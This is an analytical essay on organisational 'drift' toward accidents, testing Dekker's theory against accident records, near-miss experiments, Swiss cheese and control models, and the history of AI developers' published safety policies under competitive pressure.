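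The NTSB's first choice was a design in which a stripped nut would not be fatal, and it wanted to rely on maintenance alone only where no such design was practicable. Dekker is therefore a little unfair when he complains that the board ended up recommending more maintenance and inspection after 250 pages of proof that they do not work. After the crash the FAA had cut the intervals to 650 hours for greasing and 2,000 for wear checks, and the NTSB warned that they could eventually grow again.

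## Evidence for drift beyond accident histories

Investigators examined Alaska Airlines' old maintenance schedules, NASA's O-ring files and the radio arrangements over northern Iraq because disasters had occurred. They worked back from each disaster to the decisions that contributed to it, which is a sensible way to explain an accident but a poor way to find out how often such decisions lead to one.

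### What working backwards leaves out

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 airlines fly the same aircraft and 400 of them gradually stretch their maintenance intervals. Over ten years, 4 of those 400 have a crash, and so do 6 of the other 600. The crash rate is 1% in both groups, so the stretching made no difference. But an investigator who opens only the files of the 4 will find a series of small extensions before each crash, and can write four convincing histories of drift. A researcher would also need the files of the 990 airlines that had no crash in order to discover that the extensions were harmless.

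Studies of drift rarely include records from organizations that did not have an accident. The comparison of Alaska Airlines with US Airways, which greased its jackscrews about as rarely, was a partial exception, but it involved too few faulty aircraft to support a conclusion.

Working backwards from an accident can also make the path to it look more directed than it was. Suppose an organisation makes ten changes to the way it works, each equally likely to widen or narrow the safety margin. About 55 in every 1,000 such organisations will narrow it at least eight times by chance alone. If accidents happen mainly to those 55, investigators will mainly read histories in which nearly every change led toward the accident, and they could easily infer a steady pressure that never existed.

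Investigators also choose which practices to trace. An airline has many maintenance intervals, and some may have become shorter while the jackscrew's became longer. If a different part had failed, the investigators would have traced that part's history instead.

Dekker is aware of hindsight and tries to reconstruct how decisions looked at the time. This makes his judgement of the people involved fairer, but hindsight still affects his choice of cases, because he already knows which airline had the accident.

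### What the theory would have to predict

In Dekker's account, a "long and steady progression of small, incremental steps" toward the boundary precedes an accident. This account combines several claims that could be true or false separately, so each needs its own test.

| Claim | What researchers should find if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Work moves in one direction | In organisations chosen before any accident, more changes narrow the margin than widen it | Changes go both ways about equally |
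| Cost and workload push it that way | Margins narrow faster where earlier measurements showed more pressure | Pressure makes no difference |
| The steps are small | Many small changes add up to most of the movement | A few large decisions account for most of it |
| Success reassures people | People take more risk after a lucky escape | They take the same risk or less |
| Lessons fade | Precautions adopted after an accident weaken over the years | The precautions last |

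The theory cannot be tested through its most general claim, that all open systems are continually adrift inside their safety envelopes. If every organisation drifts and only some have accidents, the theory is consistent with both an accident and a century without one.

### Twenty-four safe flights

Before the *Challenger* accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. Vaughan notes that, according to the Rogers Commission, this record strengthened NASA leaders' belief that the shuttle was operational. How much the record justified that belief can be worked out fairly exactly.

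If the chance *p* of losing a shuttle is the same on every flight and flights are independent, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. This is 5% when *p* is 11.7%, or roughly one flight in nine. At the usual 95% confidence level, 24 safe flights therefore rule out failure rates above 11.7% but not lower ones. NASA would have needed 299 safe flights in a row to rule out rates above 1 in 100, and 2,995 to rule out rates above 1 in 1,000.

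Even this weak guarantee assumes that *p* stayed the same. If margins were shrinking, the early flights were safer than the later ones, and their success is a poor guide to the next launch. Suppose the risk begins at 0.1% and doubles every three flights. The chance of 24 safe flights is then about 35%, so such a record would not be surprising. But the risk on flight 25 is about 26%, more than twice the upper limit. The limit still applies to the average risk over the first 24 flights, about 4% in this example, but not to the risk on flight 25.

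Engineers who fix faults as they find them may instead make flight 25 much safer than the average. A count of safe landings looks the same whether the system is improving, deteriorating or unchanged, so finding out which is happening requires other evidence.

Dekker cites the writer William Langewiesche, who argued, contrary to Murphy's law, that everything that can go wrong usually goes right, and that people then draw the wrong conclusion.

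### How people interpret a lucky escape

The arithmetic shows that people *should not* take much comfort from a short run of successes. To find out whether they do, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University and their colleagues have run a series of experiments on near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) narrows the term to good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes disasters that somebody prevented by a heroic last-minute effort.

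In the first study in Dillon and Tinsley (2008), *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager. Each read that the manager's decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose project failed. Dillon and Tinsley regard this as a missed chance to learn. It may also affect who runs things later, since an organisation that rates managers this way will promote lucky managers as well as careful ones.

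Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. They showed participants data on failures and asked them to choose between a riskier and a safer course of action. In one of these experiments, they left out a final paragraph about near misses for the comparison group. The participants who had read about near misses were more inclined to take the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the statistical risk that people calculate from the risk they feel. Near misses lowered the felt risk, but people did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability. If this also happens at work, an engineer could become steadily more relaxed about a risk while writing the same figure in the risk assessment every year, and a reviewer who compared the assessments would not see the change.

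Later experiments used natural disasters. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that news of an earlier near miss can make people feel safer than they should. According to Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a press release about that work, the effect appeared among professional risk experts as well as the general public. This matters for drift because the people who accept small changes in a dangerous industry are usually experts.

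Whether a near miss reassures people depends on the details they hear about it. In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), participants considered a hurricane threat after reading about an earlier near miss that was harmless, one with vivid bad consequences, or none. Those who read about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. They had become more optimistic, although their general appetite for risk had not changed. Telling people only that a near miss did no damage may therefore be worse than not telling them about it.

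People also differ in how they interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures whether someone tends to see near misses as signs of resilience or of vulnerability. The answers helped predict how people responded to a near-miss scenario. Two engineers with the same training might therefore draw opposite lessons from the same damaged part.

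### From the laboratory to the organisation

In these experiments the researchers stipulate that the good outcome was luck, so they can tell whether a participant judges it correctly. Engineers seldom know whether a good outcome was luck. When O-rings came back damaged from shuttle flights before the *Challenger* accident, the surviving rubber could have meant that the joint had plenty of margin or that the crew had been lucky, and engineers had to work out which. If a flood stops just below the top of a wall, it is reasonable to conclude that the wall is high enough for floods of that size. The experiments show that people tend to be reassured without good reason, but not that every reassuring judgement in an organisation is a mistake.

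Most of these studies also concern one decision by one person. An article on PreventionWeb describes group decisions as a logical next step for the research, and raises the question of which view would win if some members of a group had experienced a reassuring near miss and others a frightening one. A worried member could correct the others or give in to them. The answer matters for drift because committees and chains of managers make most of the decisions that accident histories describe.

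*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a telephone survey of 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida, conducted in 2019 during five days when forecasters expected the hurricane to hit. It never made landfall there. Some months later, 255 of the same residents answered a second survey, and they were less worried about flooding than before.

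This fits the experiments but adds little to them, because people would probably worry less on a calm day than with a Category 5 hurricane approaching, whatever they concluded from the near miss. To separate the effect of the near miss from that of the calm weather, researchers would need to ask how worried people had been before the storm formed, or see what they did when the next one came.

NASA's own records provide more direct evidence. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2013 study in which Dillon, Tinsley and two co-authors charted the anomalies that NASA reported on shuttle missions before and after each of the two disasters. NASA reported far more anomalies on the early missions than on those leading up to the accidents. The study includes missions on which nothing went wrong, so it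 depends less on hindsight than an account of one faulty part.

Dillon and her co-authors thought the fall in reports more likely meant that people had stopped regarding some of the anomalies as worth reporting than that NASA's engineers were solving problems. For example, foam loss, which destroyed *Columbia*, had occurred on at least 30 earlier missions. Only months before the accident, NASA downgraded it from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item", even though the fault continued. Researchers would need to show the same for many of the other missing reports before attributing the whole decline to normalization.

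### Whether organisations learn mainly from failure

If success misleads people, organisations should learn more from failure than from success. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn*, tested this on organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. They concluded that these organisations had learned more from their failures, and that this knowledge faded more slowly than knowledge from successes. This fits drift theory fairly well, because an organisation that goes a long time without failures would learn little and lose what it had learned.

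A University of Colorado Denver press release, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), goes further and says that organisations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run. This seems to be another selection problem, because an organisation that fails and closes has no later launches to count.

The statistical method behind many such studies has a more serious flaw. Researchers typically count an organisation's past successes and failures, then use a regression to estimate how each total relates to the chance that the next attempt fails. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that this method tends to find learning from failure even in random data.

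Suppose a hospital's operations go in this order: success, success, success, failure, success, success, failure. The first four operations had no earlier failures, and the next three had exactly one. Each group ends in a failure because a failure is what starts the next group, so the failure always comes when the group's count of successes is highest. A regression that compares operations with the same number of earlier failures will therefore show failure becoming more likely as successes accumulate. It will offset this by estimating that earlier failures make later ones less likely. The hospital will appear to learn from its failures, even though the order of outcomes could be random.

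The running totals cause a second problem. Each total includes every past result, but the usual test of statistical significance assumes that the influence of old results dies away. When the researchers generated 1,000 random data sets, each with 1,000 outcomes and a failure rate of 1%, most produced "significant" results.

They then applied the method to 41,704 real liver transplants at 99 American centres, counting a death within a day as a failure. The results showed strong evidence of learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as when they assigned the deaths to patients at random.

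As an alternative, the researchers asked whether a death affected the next few operations at the same centre. They found no direct evidence of learning in more than 111,000 transplants between 1989 and 2011. After one patient died within a day, the next was, if anything, about 0.7 percentage points more likely to do so, compared with a base rate of about 1.1%. This estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero. Earlier deaths among the last ten operations made no clear difference.

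Hospitals may still learn from deaths despite this result. On this test, a centre that spent three months reviewing a death before changing its procedure would look the same as one that had learned nothing. The data also identify the centre but not the surgeon. The researchers list Madsen and Desai among the users of the standard method but do not claim to have refuted them, since particular controls may reduce the problem. Still, nobody should rely heavily on the rocket study's finding until somebody has checked it with a method that passes the random-data test.

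### How long the lessons last

Drug companies provide better evidence that organisations forget what they learn from serious errors. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, used the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents to develop a theory. According to this theory, a serious error shifts an organisation's focus toward safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency or innovation. The effect weakens with time, the other aims return, and a new error follows. They then tested the theory on every company that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004.

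This design avoids the main weakness of the accident histories, because the researchers included companies whether or not anything had gone wrong and did not test the theory on the cases that had suggested it. In Avnet's *Never Again…*, one of the researchers says there were 146 companies and that 33% of them, or about 48, had a serious drug error. The researchers found that those companies then applied for significantly fewer patents and did more drug testing, but that this shift toward safety weakened over time.

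"Forgetting" is only one interpretation of that. A company that has just had trouble with a drug may have extra tests to run, perhaps because a regulator requires them, and its testing will drop once they are finished, even if nobody has forgotten anything. Patents and tests also measure where a company puts its effort, which is related to its safety margin but not the same. A company could return to its old level of testing and still be safer than before if the tests had led it to a better procedure.

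The University of Texas at Austin press release *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* extends the cycle to organisations in all industries, but evidence from one industry over eight years and a space agency cannot support that. The finding does agree with what happened to NASA's safety staff in the 1990s, and it comes from companies that were not selected for having had a disaster. The fading of lessons is therefore one of the better supported parts of drift theory, along with the tendency to misread lucky success.

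### A steady direction and an inevitable accident

The drug companies fit the idea of a *steady* movement toward danger less well, because they swung toward safety after an error and away from it later. Between errors they may well have moved in the direction Dekker describes, but a theory of drift has to allow for the swings back toward safety and explain why some are larger or last longer than others.

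There is surprisingly little direct evidence on the direction of drift. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for work on normalization of deviance and found 147 papers, of which 33 met their criteria for studies of safety in high-risk industries. They describe this literature as mostly conceptual. They did not grade the quality of the papers because the usual tools assess how reliable a study's data are and do not suit conceptual papers or case studies. Production pressure was among the main themes they identified, which shows that many writers consider it important but does not measure its effect.

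Even the best documented series of steps is short. Alaska Airlines changed its greasing interval five times between 1985 and 1996, lengthening it four times and shortening it once. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least four of the five would lengthen the interval about 19% of the time. This test is crude because it ignores the size of the changes, and the interval more than tripled overall. The test also favors finding drift, since the case is well known only because of a crash.

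Other airlines had apparently not extended their intervals as far as Alaska. In the manufacturer's 1991 survey, the average interval among airlines that flew MD-80s was still within the range in the earlier planning documents, while Alaska went well beyond that range that year. If cost pressure pushes all airlines toward longer intervals, either something was holding many of the others back or Alaska was under more pressure than most. A single survey is not enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether the average was rising.

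There is even less evidence that drift makes an accident *inevitable*. Even without drift, any activity with a constant risk will eventually have an accident. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%. Drift adds to that inevitability only if the safety margin keeps shrinking and nobody restores it in time. But people do restore margins without an accident to prompt them. Alaska Airlines shortened its greasing interval in 1987, and the F-16 squadron leader in the operation over Iraq made a special effort to get the helicopter schedule.

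Researchers could test the direction of drift without waiting for a disaster by choosing a group of airlines in advance and recording every change to their maintenance intervals for critical parts, along with separate yearly figures for their finances and staffing. If drift theory is right, intervals should lengthen more often than they shorten, most of all at the airlines under the greatest pressure. Much of this data may already exist, since US airlines have to keep the regulator informed of their maintenance programmes, and most of it would concern aircraft that never crashed.

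## Whether barrier models are static

Researchers would need a model of accidents to interpret even a complete record of changes to an airline's maintenance intervals over thirty years. The Swiss cheese model is among the most popular, but Dekker argued in 2004 that models of its type cannot represent such a history.

Dekker accepts that an analyst could accurately draw the regulator, the manufacturer, the airline, the maintenance facility and the technician in the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 as five slices, each with a hole. He objects that people inside these organisations had not seen the holes as holes, and that the build-up of weaknesses "is not modeled". He calls barrier models structuralist because they describe an organisation as parts in a fixed arrangement, and he concludes that such models "are static".

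"Static" covers three complaints that need separate answers. The first is that the picture leaves out time. The second, which Dekker presses hardest, is that it records holes without explaining how they form. The third is that a row of separate slices leaves out whatever weakens several of them together. Dekker suggests this problem when he writes that no organisation, not even a regulator, is immune to scarcity and competition. Larouzee and Le Coze quote Leveson's more direct objection that the model assumes independent barriers.

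### Whether the picture has time in it

Reason wrote four years before Dekker's paper that the holes in the barriers keep opening, closing and moving. In his model, active failures and latent conditions also have different timescales. At Chernobyl, as Reason points out, operators switched off successive safety systems, so the holes opened one after another.

But holes can open and close without the barrier getting any worse. If a forgetful grandfather leaves the pool alarm off one afternoon a month all year, a hole opens and closes each month, but the family is as safe in December as it was in January. If he leaves it off one afternoon a month in spring and ten afternoons a month by autumn, the barrier is drifting. Reason's description fits both cases and doesn't distinguish them.

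Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason differently. As far as they know, his critics address only his 2000 drawing, although he had published several earlier versions. One from 1995 runs from top to bottom and has double-headed arrows for feedback. It also distinguishes an organisation's culture, which is fairly stable, from the climate of a particular workplace, which can change quickly. Reason soon abandoned this version, and they know of no later publication that used it. The objection is therefore somewhat unfair to Reason, although it does apply to the drawing most people have in mind. Even the feedback arrows do not show whether a barrier is weaker than it was last year, which would require attaching numbers to the slices.

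### Barrier arithmetic with a calendar

Many barriers fail silently. A pool alarm with a dead sensor looks just like a working one until something falls in or somebody tests it. Suppose sensors die at a rate of *r* per year, and the family tests the alarm every *T* years and immediately repairs any fault. The chance that the alarm is dead is zero right after a test, about *rt* after *t* years, and about *rT* just before the next test. Because this chance rises almost linearly, its average over the interval is about *rT*/2.

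If *r* is 0.02, about one alarm in fifty fails each year, and the average probability that an alarm is out of action is 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.05 with tests every five years. (The straight-line approximation slightly overstates the risk, and the exact five-year figure is 0.048.) For three independent barriers, the chance that all three are out of action is 0.01³, or one in a million, with yearly tests and 0.05³, or 125 in a million, with five-yearly tests. The longer interval makes each barrier five times as likely to be out of action, and all three together 125 times as likely, without any change to the equipment.

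These figures assume that the test dates of the three barriers are unrelated. If the family tests everything on the same day, all three barriers are most likely to have failed just before the next test. The average of (*rt*)³ over the interval is then *r*³*T*³/4, twice the *r*³*T*³/8 obtained by multiplying the three averages. Spacing the tests evenly lowers the average to *r*³*T*³/12.

| When the family tests the three barriers | All three out, yearly tests | All three out, five-yearly tests |
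|---|---|---|
| On unrelated dates | 1 in a million | 125 in a million |
| All on the same day | 2 in a million | 250 in a million |
| Evenly spaced | 0.7 in a million | 83 in a million |

An average also doesn't show how high the risk gets. Just before the three barriers are tested together, which happens every five years, each has about a 10% chance of having failed, so the chance that all three have failed is about one in a thousand.

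Protection can decline even when the family tests on schedule and logs every test. Suppose the yearly test finds only nine in ten faults and the rest are never found. These hidden faults accumulate in each barrier at 0.002 a year. After twenty years, each barrier has about a 4% chance of containing one, on top of the 0.9% average from faults that the test does find. The chance that all three barriers are out at once has risen from about one in a million to about 118 in a million, nearly as high as if the family tested only every five years.

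The complaint that barrier models leave out time is true of the drawing but not of barrier models in general. An engineer can let every number change with time and calculate the effect on the whole system. This would help a committee considering a longer test interval, because members could see how much risk the total change adds, as well as how much the latest step adds. But *r* and *T* are inputs, so the formula gives the risk of testing every five years without explaining why a family or an airline would move from one year to five.

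### Whether the model explains how holes form

Dekker argues that calling a long maintenance interval a hole does not help an investigator find out how the interval came about. His example is the industry groups that wrote maintenance guidance for airliners. They produced one document in 1970 and another in 1980, then revised the second in 1988 and 1993. Their membership kept changing, and they were learning from the airlines how the aircraft behaved in service. Drawing such a group as a slice makes it look like a finished object, even though its members were still working out what the rules should be.

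Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) does explain how protection declines. It describes organisations as moving between production and protection. During a long quiet period they tend to trade protection for output, and an accident pushes them back toward protection. The book also discusses the forces that drive an organisation toward the greatest possible resistance to its hazards. Because this account allows movement in both directions, it fits the drug companies' swings toward and away from safety rather better than Dekker's steady progression does.

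In the same book, Reason makes a remark that fits the drawing poorly. Larouzee and Le Coze quote him as finding it "often very hard to distinguish productive and protective system elements", because people such as pilots and air traffic controllers serve both purposes. If managers ask a controller to handle more aircraft an hour, the same instruction raises output and weakens a barrier. Someone who has drawn the controller as a slice, separate from production, may not notice that the barrier has weakened.

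Reason's theory of decline is therefore in the prose that accompanies the slices. He also compared latent conditions to germs already living in a body. He hypothesised that a more complex system can contain more of these conditions, and that people higher in an organisation have more power to create them. These hypotheses help an investigator decide where to look, but they do not predict whether an organisation will have more weaknesses next year than this year.

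### Hopkins's defence

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, defended the model in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), an essay for a volume in Reason's honour. He argues that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, rather than because several sound barriers fail by an extraordinary coincidence. He adds that anyone who asks why the barriers were missing will find causes in the organisation.

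Hopkins points out that Reason's 1997 book has a fuller drawing as well as the famous one. A triangle below the barriers traces unsafe acts back to workplace conditions, and those conditions back to the organisation. Another path leads from the organisation to the barriers without passing through unsafe acts by front-line staff. He places both space shuttle accidents on this path, because the decisions that caused them came before launch and the crews did nothing unsafe.

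Much of the essay deals with a different accusation, that the Swiss cheese model restates an older theory. In the 1930s the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich compared an accident to a row of falling dominoes, and Leveson has called Reason's slices a reinvention of the dominoes. Hopkins replies that a falling domino knocks over the next one, while the failure of one barrier normally leaves the next to stop the accident. This is a good reply, but it does not address drift, because a model can avoid the domino assumption and still not explain how its barriers weaken.

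Hopkins's answer to Dekker has a similar limitation, because it addresses Dekker's 2015 book *Safety Differently*. Hopkins reads Dekker there as accusing the model of treating human error as the end of the explanation. He replies that if somebody misread a dial, an investigator using the model would then ask whether the dial was badly lit. But in the 2004 paper Dekker had already accepted that these models direct attention to the organisation behind an error. He wanted to know how the organisation had come to be that way. "Too few inspectors" is an organisational cause, but it describes a condition at one moment. The investigator still has to find out when the inspectors left, who chose not to replace them and why that seemed reasonable, and the model allows these questions but does not prompt them.

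A more useful part of Hopkins's defence is about which causes an investigator must find to prevent accidents. A *sufficient* cause brings about the accident by itself, as long as nothing else changes. A *necessary* cause is one without which the accident would not have happened. Dekker doubts that anyone can know enough about a workplace to predict its future. Hopkins agrees, but he thinks an investigator needs only necessary causes, particularly those somebody can control. For example, the child would not have reached the pool if the gate had been shut, and the family can act on that without a theory of how gates come to be open.

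For an isolated lapse, this seems right. With drift, the family may shut the gate and find it propped open again by August, because the path to the garden table still runs through it. Hopkins could reply that the path's position is also a necessary cause, and that a builder can change it. That is true, but the family would have found that cause by watching how people carry trays. Likewise, an investigator who traces a missing barrier to a budget needs another theory, such as Rasmussen's gradients, to explain what happened to the budget.

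### Controls against decay

Hopkins notes that the Swiss cheese model generalises easily to *bow-tie* analysis, which companies now use widely for major hazards. The centre of a bow-tie diagram represents the moment when people lose control of the hazard. Lines connect it to possible causes on the left and possible consequences on the right, with barriers along the lines. For the pool, the central event might be a child alone at the water's edge, with the gate as a barrier on the left and the alarm as a barrier on the right.

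An analyst can also list the conditions that might weaken each barrier and add a control against each condition. Under the alarm, the family could write "false alarms in wind make people switch it off". The control might be a less sensitive setting and a weekly check that the alarm is on. A bow-tie with decay controls answers part of Dekker's complaint, because the family can make it in spring, before anything has gone wrong, and use it to plan for barriers weakening.

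A bow-tie can address only the kinds of decay that the analyst thinks of. A family that worries about wind may not foresee that guests will ask for quiet during a party. The weekly check is also a barrier, and the people who got tired of the alarm can get tired of the check. The analyst could add another control to protect the check but must stop somewhere, and the last control depends on someone continuing to carry it out. A good bow-tie therefore lists known causes of decay but does not predict how strong they will be.

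Dekker is largely right that the barriers in these models do not themselves explain why holes form. Reason explained in words why protection declines, and bow-ties only provide a place to write the reasons down. This need not be a serious fault when people use a model to count and check defences, but it becomes one when an investigator mistakes a complete list of holes for a complete account of the accident.

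### Pressure on several barriers at once

A diagram that shows defences as separate slices can leave out a shared cause of their weaknesses. The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, which leaked poisonous gas in 1984, is an example. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson describes how cost cutting and political pressure led the plant's owners to eliminate refrigeration, put off maintenance, reduce the workforce and change how they replaced workers on a shift. On a barrier diagram these could be four holes in four slices. But they came from the same pressures, so if one defence was weak, there was little reason to expect the others to be sound.

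Dekker quotes a similar observation from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Outside pressures influenced the shuttle programme's schedules and budget priorities, which in turn affected safety oversight, staffing, facility maintenance and contractor workload.

In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) argues that culture is uniquely suited to creating and sustaining gaps that line up across an organisation's defences, because it reaches all of them. A poor safety culture could therefore keep the gaps lined up for years, whereas in his better-known article of 2000 they line up "momentarily", which sounds more like bad luck.

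Hopkins also acknowledges that barriers are often not fully independent, and adds that this "is not the fault of the model". He has a point, since the model doesn't require anyone to multiply the barriers' failure rates. But the drawing shows slices with nothing connecting them, so a reader could easily assume that they fail independently.

A small calculation shows how much that assumption can matter. Suppose three barriers each fail 1% of the time in normal conditions and 30% of the time when the organisation is under pressure, which is a tenth of the time. Within each period, the barriers fail independently.

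Each barrier's average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 3.9%. An analyst who multiplied the three averages would expect all three barriers to fail together about 0.006% of the time. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.3³, or about 0.27%, roughly 45 times higher. Nearly all of the joint failures occur during the tenth of the time when the organisation is under pressure. An analyst with separate records for each barrier would have to compare the dates of the failures to see this.

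With the same figures, an analyst who relies on averages will expect a fourth barrier to make joint failure about 26 times rarer. If the pressure weakens that barrier like the others, joint failure will become only about 3.3 times rarer, because the fourth barrier is weak when the others are. If it has its own budget and staff and its failure probability stays at 1% throughout, joint failure becomes 100 times rarer. Protecting one barrier from the pressure can therefore reduce joint failure more than adding several that are exposed to it.

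Pressure can also act through the test schedule. If a manager lengthens the test interval from one year to five for one of the three barriers in the earlier example, the chance of joint failure rises fivefold. If a budget cut lengthens all three intervals by the same amount, the chance rises 125-fold.

Barrier arithmetic can therefore easily include shared pressure, even though the picture leaves it out. Engineers already try to allow for failures with a shared source, which they call *common cause* failures. But an analyst cannot work out the size of the effect from the barriers. The 30% and the tenth of the time are invented, and real values would have to come from evidence about the organisation, such as how often staff skip checks when money is short.

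### Drift as the erosion of constraints

Dekker thought models of control might do better. Leveson had proposed one called STAMP, in which safety depends on continually enforcing constraints, or limits on what people and equipment may do, such as keeping a gate shut while a child is in the garden. Each level of an organisation enforces constraints on the level below, from the legislature down to the machine. In this model, drift is the gradual loosening of the constraints or their enforcement.

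To enforce a constraint, a person or device needs a goal, a way to act, an idea of how the thing it controls works, and information about that thing's current state. Each of these can deteriorate. The parents still want the gate shut and are able to shut it, but they think it closes by itself, and nobody has told them about the flowerpot. An analyst using STAMP would ask in June how the parents would find out that the gate was open. The Swiss cheese model leads less naturally to that question.

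Leveson also includes a kind of decline that is hard to see as a hole in a barrier. Parts of a system can change while the controls around them stay the same, which she calls asynchronous evolution, a term from the French researcher Jacques Leplat. In her example, the safety analysis for a heart pacemaker assumed that patients were adults who would lie quietly in a doctor's office while someone programmed the device. That assumption stopped being true when doctors began to give pacemakers to children, but the controls stayed the same.

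This helps to explain why a weakening goes uncorrected, but it explains less about why the weakening starts. On that question, Leveson follows Rasmussen in arguing that the way people adapt their work is not random and "should be predictable and potentially controllable". Her paper does not make such a prediction, though. It gives no rate at which constraints erode, and her group had applied the model only to accidents that had already happened. For one of them, the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Canada, the group modelled how the controls had changed and degraded over time and what had driven the changes, which is more than a row of slices can show.

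Dekker himself cautions that the levels of control are the analyst's invention, and that a simple hierarchy probably oversimplifies a group like the one that wrote the airlines' maintenance guidance. Its members came from the regulator, the manufacturers and the airlines, so it is not obvious who was controlling whom.

The control model is still better for explaining why barriers weaken, because it makes the analyst look for the information that should have prompted a correction. For Flight 261, it would have drawn attention to the wear measurements that mechanics did not have to record. The barrier arithmetic would instead have been useful for estimating how much protection the airline lost each time it lengthened the interval between checks.

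## AI developers' safety commitments under commercial pressure

Alaska Airlines had kept its maintenance records, so investigators could reconstruct how far it had stretched its maintenance intervals, but nobody added up the changes until an aircraft had crashed. Changes to AI developers' safety rules are easier to track. Several developers have published such rules since 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its old versions online with a log of changes. Anyone can compare the company's past and current promises without waiting for an accident.

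Under most of these rules, the developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to build a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has that ability. Anthropic calls its rules the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Each company writes its own rules and judges whether it has followed them.

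### What the companies promised and what replaced it

A company may change a published rule because the rule did not work, or because it has openly decided to promise less while its competitors promise little. It may also drift through a series of small steps whose total effect nobody in charge has weighed. The changes below come from the log at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was in force before the 2026 rewrite, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's earlier limit is given as Fortune (2025) reported it.

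| Company and date | Earlier rule | Replacement | Stated reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests for dangerous abilities every three months | Every six months | The short interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones | Correction |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A buffer of a sixfold scale-up before a danger threshold | Informal forecasts | Nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence | Correction |
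| Anthropic, March 2025 | Define the next safety level's tests by the time models reach the current level | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels | Correction |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard leaves out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Leaves out all sophisticated insiders | The threats at that level did not warrant it | Unclear |
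| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Public goals, with delays promised only in certain competitive situations | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful set the pace | Open decision under competition |
| Anthropic, February to July 2026 | Extra precautions once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Once models can replace the whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress | The threshold was hard to define | Closest to drift |
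| Anthropic, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports for all staff with regular clearance | For at least 200 employees | Some material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company | Correction |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release above "medium" risk | "High" risk allowed with safeguards, and requirements may change if rivals lack them | Safety depends more on real-world safeguards as models improve | Open decision, partly a correction |

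Anthropic tightened other rules over the same period. In 2024 it added a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, and in April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, demand external reviews. With a few exceptions like the 2024 threshold, the tightening concerns what Anthropic must write down or show to others, while the loosening concerns when it must hold a model back, a difference that counting the changes in each direction would not show.

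The change of May 2025 is hard to classify because of its timing. Anthropic narrowed its stricter standard on 14 May, while all its models were still under a lower one, and had to apply the stricter standard before the end of the month. It argued, reasonably, that the danger at that level came mostly from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that theft by a few employees added little. But Anthropic also had an obvious interest in finding such an argument, because it would soon have to meet the standard.

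OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allowed the release of "high" risk models, and according to Fortune, the company said it would even consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Another press report, *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), describes the clause as allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, and attributes the clause to competitive pressure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI made the change right before releasing its o3 model.

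An outside assessment, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credits the revision with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, and with covering the risks of misaligned models inside the company. It also criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

When a clause lets developers lower their safety requirements in response to rivals, lower requirements can spread. If one careless developer releases a dangerous system and a second lowers its requirements in response, a third with the same clause can cite both. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a clause that works in the opposite direction: if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. But the policy does not promise to delay a model in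 the meantime.

### The pledge to pause

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If it could not provide the required safeguards or a temporary equivalent, it would withdraw the model from customers, delete the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or pause the training of equally capable models, depending on which safeguards were missing. It expected to need these steps rarely.

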